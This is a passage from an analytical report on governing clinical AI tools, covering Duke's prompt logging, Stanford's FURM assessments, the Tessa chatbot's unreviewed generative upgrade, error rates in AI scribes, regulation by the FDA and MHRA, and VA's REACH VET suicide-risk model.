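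By August clinicians had used 752 saved prompts, two of which had been approved for use across the whole health system. Many people save a prompt only for themselves, so the rest weren't necessarily waiting for approval. Saved prompts accounted for only 19% of tasks. The larger gap in oversight was the other 81%, where the only review of the prompt was whatever the clinician did with the answer.

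Yeh and colleagues preferred to let anyone write prompts and to log every task with its answer and citations. They argue against allowing only approved prompts because restrictions had led people to develop prompts in personal documents, where nobody could oversee them. Duke can use the log to rerun old tasks after a change of model and to find the users affected by a fault. This approach gives Duke less control before use but better detection and response afterwards, and it probably suits a tool with 46,485 prompts. It works only if somebody reads the log, and Yeh and colleagues did not have a complete record of incidents.

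### Stanford's FURM assessments

Stanford Health Care took a more economic approach to predictive models. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh et al., 2024) describes the Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models (FURM) assessments that Stanford requires for every AI system proposed for deployment.

A FURM assessment has three stages. In the first, Stanford's data scientists define the problem, estimate the cost, interview staff and patients about ethical concerns, and simulate how much good the model would do. The simulation accounts for how many staff can act on the results, because a model that correctly flags 100 patients a week is of little use to a clinic that can see ten. The second stage covers local testing and installation. The third is for planning a silent trial, a live trial and monitoring, including when to update or retire the model.

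Two of the first six systems went ahead: one that screened for blocked arteries in the legs and one that improved the documentation and billing codes for hospital stays. Most of the reasons for holding back the others were financial. A tool to spot heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year, and one to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department required hiring nurses. For a sepsis model, the assessors noted that nobody had tried it in a clinical setting and that it was unclear what "safety testing" would mean. FURM was thus better at detecting poor investments than faulty models, although rejecting a model because it isn't useful also avoids any faults it has.

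When staff proposed using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, Stanford gave it only a partial assessment. Callahan and colleagues write that estimates of usefulness and cost "were not needed", so the assessors concentrated on ethics and the project went on to a pilot. Simulating the tool's usefulness would have been hard, because the simulation starts from how often a model is right, and a draft reply is not simply right or wrong. But it was fair to ask whether the tool was useful, since drafts save time only if a doctor can check one faster than write one. A pilot can test this, and perhaps the assessors were relying on it to do so.

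Stanford later seems to have brought back the question of a tool's value. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, says that FURM assessments now consider this value in advance, including benefits other than revenue. He gives the example of scribes, which Stanford uses to help doctors see patients better rather than see more of them. He also describes three kinds of monitoring, which cover whether the system keeps working, how well the model performs and how it affects operations.

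For general-purpose models, Stanford also reversed the order of the first stage. A FURM assessment begins with a defined problem, but after ChatGPT appeared, Stanford gave its whole workforce a secure version to experiment with and watched how they used it. Stanford drew on what it saw to develop ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, much as Scout does. When staff kept asking ChatEHR for the same thing, Stanford turned the request into an *automation*, a fixed prompt that runs on a defined group of patients. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page lists seven workflows that use automations, including one that helps place patients in the right care setting.

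Hospitals can validate an automation with the skills they used on predictive models, because it has one purpose, one group of patients and often an answer that a person can check against the chart. A validator can take 300 patients, have nurses decide where each one belongs and count how often the automation's answer differs from theirs. Duke's saved prompts have the same advantage. However, neither Stanford nor Duke could give every prompt a full review. In 2024 Stanford had the staff for one FURM assessment a month, and at that rate reviewing Duke's 752 saved prompts would take more than 60 years.

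About 60% of ChatEHR's use comes through the route that serves automations, according to the lab's page, and the other 40% comes from clinicians typing their own questions. The summary of *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine* reports that Stanford learned from piloting and deploying the system that benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions, are insufficient for monitoring this kind of use. A clinician may ask something that no benchmark contains about a patient whose record no tester has read, and a validator has to open that patient's chart to check the answer.

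## The Tessa chatbot: trial evidence for a scripted system and its generative successor

A test result applies only to the version tested, which is why banks worry about vendors updating models without telling them. The clearest known case is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Researchers tested a version that could send only prewritten replies. The company that ran Tessa later added a feature that generated new replies, and in May 2023 users reported that the chatbot was giving dieting advice.

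### A chatbot with prewritten replies

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The programme worked better with a human moderator, but MDedge reports that moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, which was too expensive to do at scale. The researchers hoped a chatbot could provide some of the same encouragement. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations, on topics such as exercise and critical comments, and ran them on a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded the work.

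*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) calls Tessa a hybrid because software judged whether a user's message was positive or negative and picked a prewritten reply to match. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore not truly rule-based, and cites its inappropriate replies as evidence. But a fixed script can also produce inappropriate replies, and Chan and colleagues used the software to reduce them. The important point for safety was that a clinician could read every possible reply before any user did.

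Even so, it was hard to write replies that suited whatever a user might type. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to take a pat on the back. Seven of the researchers read transcripts at least once a month from December 2019 to May 2020, looking for replies like this. The transcripts covered 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 messages from Tessa. The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, so that Tessa thanked the user for thinking about the question. The new reply still didn't address a user's plan not to eat.

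The reviewers spent at most 60 hours reading, or about a second and a half per line. They could go that fast because they kept seeing the same scripted lines. They had no scoring guide and did not measure how often they agreed, so they probably missed some faults. But once they rewrote a line, every later user got the new version. With a generative model, reviewers have to read each reply as new text, and correcting one doesn't stop the model from producing something similar for the next user.

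Chan and colleagues recommended reviewing transcripts even after a chatbot was "finalized", because a later change could cause new problems. This had happened in January 2020, when they added a reminder message and some users could no longer unsubscribe.

### The trial

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 352 to the chatbot and 348 to a waiting list, and followed them for six months. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) gives these differences between the groups:

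| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | d = −0.20 | d = −0.19 |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 | No significant difference |
| Belief that thin is ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds ratio for remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 (95% interval 1.37 to 4.11) | 2.13 (1.26 to 3.59) |

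Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is small, and means that the average woman with the chatbot improved more than about 58% of the women on the waiting list did. The odds ratios look more impressive because they compare odds rather than probabilities. If 80% of the waiting list had stayed well, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 89% of the chatbot group did, not that women with the chatbot were twice as likely to stay well.

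Evelyn Attia, a Columbia psychiatrist on NEDA's research council, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary", because comparing Tessa with a waiting list cannot show whether it works better than another programme. The criticism is fair, but the trial was still reasonable evidence that the scripted Tessa was better than nothing for women at high risk.

NEDA agreed to put Tessa on its website, and the researchers hoped to launch it in February 2022. Fitzsimmons-Craft called this the fastest move from research to practice she had seen. NEDA planned to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to people at high risk. The trial had tested prevention in women without an eating disorder, so the plan went beyond the evidence even before anyone added generative AI.

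### The helpline, the dieting advice and the withdrawal

On 31 March 2023 NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, emailed volunteers that the organization would close its helpline after more than 20 years and "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa. NPR reported the closure on 24 May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

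Gizmodo reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar replies. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and outsiders could not tell how many had received such advice. Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people. A general safety filter would probably have let it through, because it is ordinary dieting advice that becomes dangerous when the reader has an eating disorder.

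NEDA said it learned of the problem on the night of Monday 29 May (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*), and it withdrew Tessa the next day. On 7 June, Thompson said the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

NEDA, Cass and the researchers gave conflicting accounts of how this happened. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said a "systems upgrade" in 2022 added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. "We were not consulted about that," she told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. Both accounts could be true if the contract entitled NEDA to upgrades and nobody explained what this one did. Fitzsimmons-Craft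 said her team's version could not "go off the rails" because the team had programmed all of its responses.

They also disagreed about earlier warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. Rauws said this was prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. The text may have come from Cass's wider platform, which supplied some ready-made modules. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, and that Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA saw a generated answer before Maxwell did, perhaps without realising that software had composed it. Outsiders would need the contract and the system's logs to settle these disagreements.

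### Why nobody caught the change

Tessa had excellent oversight on paper, but only for the scripted version. An ethics board had approved the research, specialists had written the conversations, and a randomised trial had found a benefit. Nobody appears to have reviewed the generative version, and an inventory that listed Tessa as a single system would not have shown the difference between the two versions.

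The faults should have been easy to detect. Any tester would have tried Maxwell's first question, and reading transcripts had exposed similar faults in 2020. It isn't clear that anyone was still reading them regularly by 2023. Ostroff and Maxwell found faults by using Tessa themselves.

In May, NEDA rightly switched Tessa off within a day. The response in October was weaker. Somebody quickly removed the snack advice, but the following June Cass and the researchers still disagreed about where it had come from. NEDA had also decided to close its helpline, so after withdrawing Tessa it had no conversational service to offer people, only a screening tool and a list of resources.

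### What a change-control rule would have to specify

No rule required Cass or NEDA to collect new evidence when the way Tessa produced its replies changed. Such a rule should not void the old evidence after every change, because if each edit had required another six-month trial, the researchers would have had to leave the reply to "Don't eat" as it was.

The rule has to identify changes that remove the reason for trusting the evidence. People could trust Tessa's replies because clinicians could check all of them in advance. The safety evidence should therefore no longer count once a user can receive a reply that no clinician has read. This test does not depend on what the vendor calls the change, which matters because the term "systems upgrade" would not have alarmed anyone.

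A rule for Tessa might have looked like this:

| Change | Does the trial still apply? | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for a reply | Yes | A second clinician reads it |
| New software for choosing among prewritten replies | Mostly | Run old user comments through it and check its choices |
| Replies composed by a model | No | Clinicians grade its answers to ordinary and hostile questions, and a new trial measures any benefit |
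| Users who already have an eating disorder | Not for them | A trial with such users |
| Use in place of a helpline | No | Whether it recognises a crisis and passes the user to a person |

The first check on a generative version need not have cost much. Clinicians could grade 300 answers in ten hours at two minutes each, and if they found no harmful ones, they could rule out rates above about 1%. Two people posted screenshots of weight-loss advice within days, so a small test might well have found it. (People who got harmless answers had less reason to post them, so the true rate is unknown.)

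The rule must also specify who reports a change. NEDA could not have ordered a retest of a feature it did not know about, so its contract should have required Cass to report changes and allowed NEDA to refuse them.

One research team plans to adapt its existing eating disorder prevention chatbot for a new group of users, 13- to 17-year-olds, and to evaluate it again with them, according to a trial listing on TrialX.

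### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The FDA can decide in advance which changes to a medical device will need a new review. A manufacturer applying to sell a device that contains AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

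The plan is meant to cover only a limited number of specific changes, which must stay within the device's intended use (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). A manufacturer that wants to go beyond these limits needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

Planning changes in advance works well for a narrow model. The maker of a sepsis alarm could plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if its AUC stayed above a set level. If Tessa had been an authorised device, a similar plan could have covered rewording its replies. Generative answers would have been much harder to include, because the plan would have had to specify how to test replies that nobody had written yet, so Cass would probably have needed a new submission.

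The procedure helps only with products that the FDA reviews. For an advisory meeting in November 2025, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined digital mental health devices to include products intended to prevent a psychiatric condition, which was Tessa's purpose. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, so a new chatbot like Tessa might still go unreviewed.

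### Generative mental-health tools

By the time of that meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them a generative product for a mental-health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from the maker of a wellness app, reports that the count had reached 1,614 by September 2026 and still included no such product.

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the advisers wanted trials to compare it with more than a waiting list and to measure how often it missed signs of danger. After release, they wanted checks for declining performance and for uses expanding beyond the original purpose. Tessa's trial would not have met the comparison standard because it used only a waiting list, and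 Tessa's planned uses had expanded beyond their original purpose.

Speakers disagreed about whether anyone could evaluate a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, thought it nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who co-wrote the Tessa paper with Chan, thought developers should keep testing their own products while the FDA audits how they do it. Jacobson's team had built Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on conversations that experts wrote. In a randomised trial, it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

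The Therabot trial shows that a generative chatbot can have supporting evidence of its own. But during the trial, staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A company that released Therabot without those staff would again be relying on evidence about a different system.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is explicitly not guidance and changes no policy. It discusses several problems that Tessa had illustrated. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to test the finished product, because results for the underlying model alone would not be enough. After a change, the manufacturer might repeat the tests the product had originally passed. The FDA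 also asked which changes manufacturers could handle internally, and what should happen when the supplier of the underlying model changes it.

Repeating the original tests would not have been enough for Tessa, because the scripted version never needed a test of whether it would invent dieting advice. When a product changes how it generates replies, somebody has to add tests for faults that the old version could not have had. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, summarises earlier FDA advice that manufacturers should compare a generative product with a non-generative alternative, and ask whether generative AI raises the product's risk class and suits its purpose. That advice would have helped with Tessa, whose non-generative alternative was the scripted version that had already passed a trial.

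The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favours this, arguing that a trial before release tests only one version of a product. Innolitics helps companies get devices through FDA review, so cheaper review would suit its clients, but the Tessa case supports its point about versions. But monitoring finds a harmful reply only after the chatbot has sent it. That may be tolerable for a tool that clinicians supervise, but it is much harder to defend for one that talks directly to people with eating disorders.

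Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. Lenz also notes that the existing rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the FDA was still planning its policy in early November. Covington thinks a formal policy could take months or years. Until then, a charity that rents a chatbot will have to put its own change-control rule in the contract.

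## AI scribes in clinics: accuracy scores and invented text

Long before AI scribes, doctors dictated notes to software, and hospitals sensibly measured its accuracy by counting the words it got wrong. AI scribes, which 73% of US hospitals were using by 2025, write the note themselves, and counting wrong words is a poor guide to whether the note is safe.

### Word error rate

The standard measure for speech recognition is:

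word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Word error rate is based on substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). It suits dictation because the correct text is what the doctor said.

The main weakness of word error rate is that it counts every word the same. If a doctor dictates a 100-word note that includes "no chest pain" and the software leaves out "no", the error rate is only 1%, but the note now records a symptom the patient doesn't have. A program that drops "the" five times from the same note gets a worse score, 5%, even though its errors don't change the meaning.

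Transcription errors were easier to catch in dictation, because the doctor knew what she had said and many mistakes looked odd. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which any reader can correct. A fluent sentence that nobody spoke is much harder to spot, and ten invented words in a 1,000-word conversation add only one percentage point to the error rate. The rate is errors divided by words spoken, so it cannot be calculated when nobody speaks.

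A summary written by an AI scribe can't be scored against a single correct text. If the scribe turns a 1,500-word conversation into a 200-word note, comparing the note with the transcript gives at least 1,300 deletions, a word error rate of about 87% or more, however good the note is. A doctor's own note is not much better as a standard, because two good doctors would word it differently and include different things. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription requires fidelity to what people said, while writing a note requires judgement about what to leave out. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a low word error rate for its transcripts, but that rate doesn't measure how well its product turns them into notes.

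### Sentences that nobody spoke

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022 and reported that it was more accurate than its competitors. In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues tested it on 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran each clip twice, looked for extra words that differed between the two runs, and checked these by hand.

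Whisper invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invented text that was the same both times a clip was transcribed. A consultation also has more room for invented text than a clip does, because the clips averaged ten seconds and a fifteen-minute consultation is as long as ninety of them. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or a false appeal to authority.

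Long pauses seem to be part of the reason Whisper invented text. It did so in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others, and the speakers with aphasia were silent for much more of the time (41% against 15%). The researchers suspected that Whisper was treating background noise as speech. The evidence for a link with silence is only moderate. A regression linked invented text to longer silences, but among speakers with aphasia, the clips with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6%). Consultations also have plenty of silence, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

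None of the rival services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented text for these 187 clips. The comparison put Whisper at a disadvantage because it had already invented text for all of them. Even so, a hospital that chose its software by word error rate could have picked the only product in the comparison that invented text.

When the researchers retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper. The problem no longer appears to be specific to OpenAI, although the researchers thought it was. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four newer speech models wrote text for 25% to 36% of recordings that contained only noise, while the paper's own model did so for 4.5%.

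Developers have found several ways to reduce the problem. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes retraining that removed over 80% of the text Whisper invented for audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes adjusting the model's internal signals, which cut the rate of invented text in a later version, large-v3, from 87% to 27%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40%, rather than 87%, for the same version without any fix, so the result depends heavily on which noises the testers choose. These figures are not error rates for consultations, where people are talking most of the time.

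### What the trials measured

The best evidence on scribes comes from randomised trials, which have mostly measured doctors' time and wellbeing. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, to Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The trial covered 72,000 patient encounters, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Nabla's users spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than the control group, and both products may have reduced burnout.

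In a second trial, groups of clinicians started using a scribe at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time spent on documentation fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day and that clinicians were less exhausted. Note quality did not fall, and the diagnostic codes used for billing became more accurate.

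Results vary more in studies without a control group. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, though the novelty of the tool may explain some of the drop. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout. Most clinicians in that study believed they were saving hours a week, but the record system's data showed a saving of only 13.6 minutes a day, even among the heaviest users.

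*Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, but the underlying studies were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found the pooled benefits too uncertain to rule out no effect. Scribes probably save a modest amount of time and make the work less tiring, which matters when so many doctors are exhausted. But a less tired doctor can still sign a wrong note, and the trial of DAX and Nabla relied on a survey to find errors instead of auditing the notes.

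### Counting errors in the notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. Some were recordings of real doctors with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each suspected error. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error they could not refute. Two clinicians checked 33 of these remaining errors between them and confirmed 32.

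Some of the errors were serious. Two products described physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. One gave a patient's name as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. Another recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A doctor who believed the note might withhold a drug the patient urgently needed. The scribes had no access to patient records, which a hospital's system might supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained an error.

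Fox and colleagues had a model review a fifth of the notes again, but told it to keep any suspected error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of rejecting every one it could defensibly reject. The share of notes found to have an error rose from 28% to 97%. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what instructions the reviewer was given.

The study had no doctors' notes for comparison, and doctors make mistakes too. It cites a vendor's evaluation that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. UW Medicine describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The scribes did worse on every aspect of quality, and for a case of back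 pain they averaged 20.3 out of 50 against the clinicians' 43.8, according to MDedge. The clinicians may have taken more care than they would at the end of a busy clinic.

Other results are more favourable. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which has an author at the scribe company Tortus AI, reports the largest sentence-by-sentence count. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found that 1.47% were invented, while the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. As with credit memos, a rate per sentence looks much better than a rate per note, because each note contains many sentences.

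*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and ten of those errors were omissions. The older method of counting errors works well for medication histories because they are narrower than clinic notes, and each drug name and dose has a right answer.

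### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

The Canadian province of Ontario did test scribes before approving them. Supply Ontario, its procurement agency, gave vendors two simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes what they found in the notes from the 20 vendors that won approval:

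- 9 of the 20 scribes invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

The vendors produced these notes on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

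Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they were enough to detect faults. The scoring gave those faults too little weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, while presence in Ontario counted for 159. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero on it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum marks in future, but it refused to give accuracy and security more weight.

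Coverage was also incomplete, because Ontario's clinics may buy scribes that are not on the list. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded staff discussing patients at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former employees.

### Documentation tools, not medical devices

Hospitals have generally adopted scribes as documentation tools. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, confirmed that status in its guidance of 29 July 2026, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under the guidance, a scribe that transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The same scribe becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis". A scribe that saves its notes and orders tests without review is also a medical device.

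This was a change from April 2025, when NHS England told hospitals to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. The Auditor General of Ontario was still citing that earlier instruction as a good example in May 2026. Doctors' groups objected to the new guidance. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) complained that responsibility would fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts, and that similar products might face different rules depending on how they were marketed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use by August and none was regulated as a device.

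The loss is limited, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. NHS England still expects hospitals to get an error rate from the supplier and to audit their own notes. But nobody has set a standard for measuring that rate, so a supplier can choose a method that makes it look low.

A hospital's own committee may not review the scribe either. If the committee was set up for predictive models, its forms have fields for an AUC and a target outcome, and a scribe has neither. The purchasing department can easily treat the scribe as better dictation software. Stanford does consider scribes in its FURM assessments, but nobody appears to have counted how often hospital committees miss them.

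### What hospitals can check instead

The quickest substitute for word error rate is a rating scale, on which clinicians score a note for qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. Scoring takes a few minutes per note, but the scores are unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two sets of ratings for the same 220 emergency notes had a correlation of 0.07, or almost none. Raters also struggle to notice what is missing. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes of all six scribes it tested as good or excellent, although it also found omissions in notes from each one.

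Comparing each statement in a note with the recording is much more informative. The automated search in *One note in three* cost about $530 for 565 notes, but a hospital that repeated it would have to send whole consultations to two AI companies. It would also need the recordings, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warns that some scribes may not store them. A hospital should settle whether recordings will be stored before it signs a contract, because without a recording or transcript nobody can tell afterwards whether a sentence was invented.

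AI judges detect added or altered content in a note more reliably than they detect omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something had been left out. Guessing would have given 50%. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, a method that also suits credit memos. Even then, one version of this method caught only a quarter of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good ones.

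Edit tracking covers every note and takes almost no effort, but a low edit rate is as hard to interpret for scribes as for credit memos. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that combined the vendor's figures on edits with a short survey. Physicians rated 356 of their 7,545 AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of those they rated. Doctors judging their own notes probably miss some errors, but a survey like this can show whether a low edit rate means the notes are accurate.

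All of these checks cover samples or come after the fact, so the main safeguard is still the doctor who signs the note. She was in the room, so she is better placed than any auditor to spot errors, but she has little time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and saves 13.6 minutes a day gains about 40 seconds per patient, so spending another 40 seconds reading each note carefully would use up all the time saved. Delegates at an MHRA workshop also worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Nobody has measured how many errors doctors catch before signing, and Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step.

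Ontario's auditor wants AI scribe software to require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. That would settle who is to blame for an error, but a doctor can confirm a review without reading the note. It would probably help more to tell doctors that the errors are in allergies, drug doses, examinations that never took place, and tests recorded as done when the doctor had only planned them.

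Patients can also catch errors in AI-written notes, because they were at the appointment. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who had agreed to AI transcription and later noticed that a medical letter wrongly recorded her as having taken the drug. A hospital that sent patients their notes and logged their corrections would have a second check that takes none of the doctor's time, though it would work only for patients who read their notes.

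## Chat assistants in US veterans' hospitals

In January 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned that the department's health service had no formal way to track the risks of the chat tools its clinicians were using. VA had appeared well prepared to oversee AI in its clinics. Its health service, the Veterans Health Administration, cares for more than nine million veterans and has run a national suicide-risk model since 2017. VA also publishes an inventory of its AI systems and has its own National Center for Patient Safety.

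### REACH VET, a model with an owner

In 2015 VA researchers showed that 381 variables from health records could help predict suicide. The head of the health service asked staff to use the finding in practice as soon as possible, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). By 2017 they had cut the variables to 61, including earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses and emergency visits, and launched the model in the REACH VET programme.

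Each month the model scores every patient the health service has treated in the past two years and lists the top 0.1% at each facility. According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a named coordinator then has a week to find a clinician for each listed veteran. The clinician has another week to review the veteran's care, make contact and record the result, and a dashboard shows which steps are missing. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that in December 2018 clinicians tried to contact 86% of the listed veterans and reached 61%. By June 2022 they were trying to contact 99%.

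The developers judged the model mainly by how well it picked out a small group of patients at high risk. In the original test, the suicide rate among the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk was 30 times the average, but the group was so small that it accounted for only 3% of the suicides.

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, recalculated the model's scores for five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 patients on the list. The model missed 98% of the deaths. Suicide is notoriously hard to predict, but the list was easily long enough to include all 179 people, so its length does not explain the misses. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, the model missed 85.5% of the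 combined total.

A weak model can still support a useful programme. McCarthy and colleagues, who worked for VA, compared veterans on the list with those ranked just below it, before and after the launch. They linked the programme to fewer documented suicide attempts but found no effect on deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. They estimated that detecting a 10% difference would have required about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may have saved some lives without the study showing it.

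In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans warned that VA's suicide risk model used men as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). That model used weights fixed in 2017. VA launched a second version in 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version added military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as variables, and dropped race and ethnicity.

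REACH VET predicted poorly, but its oversight was fairly good. Researchers could measure its failures because death records show who died and how. VA also had an office that was responsible for the model and could change it, though a new version took eight years.

### The inspector general's warning

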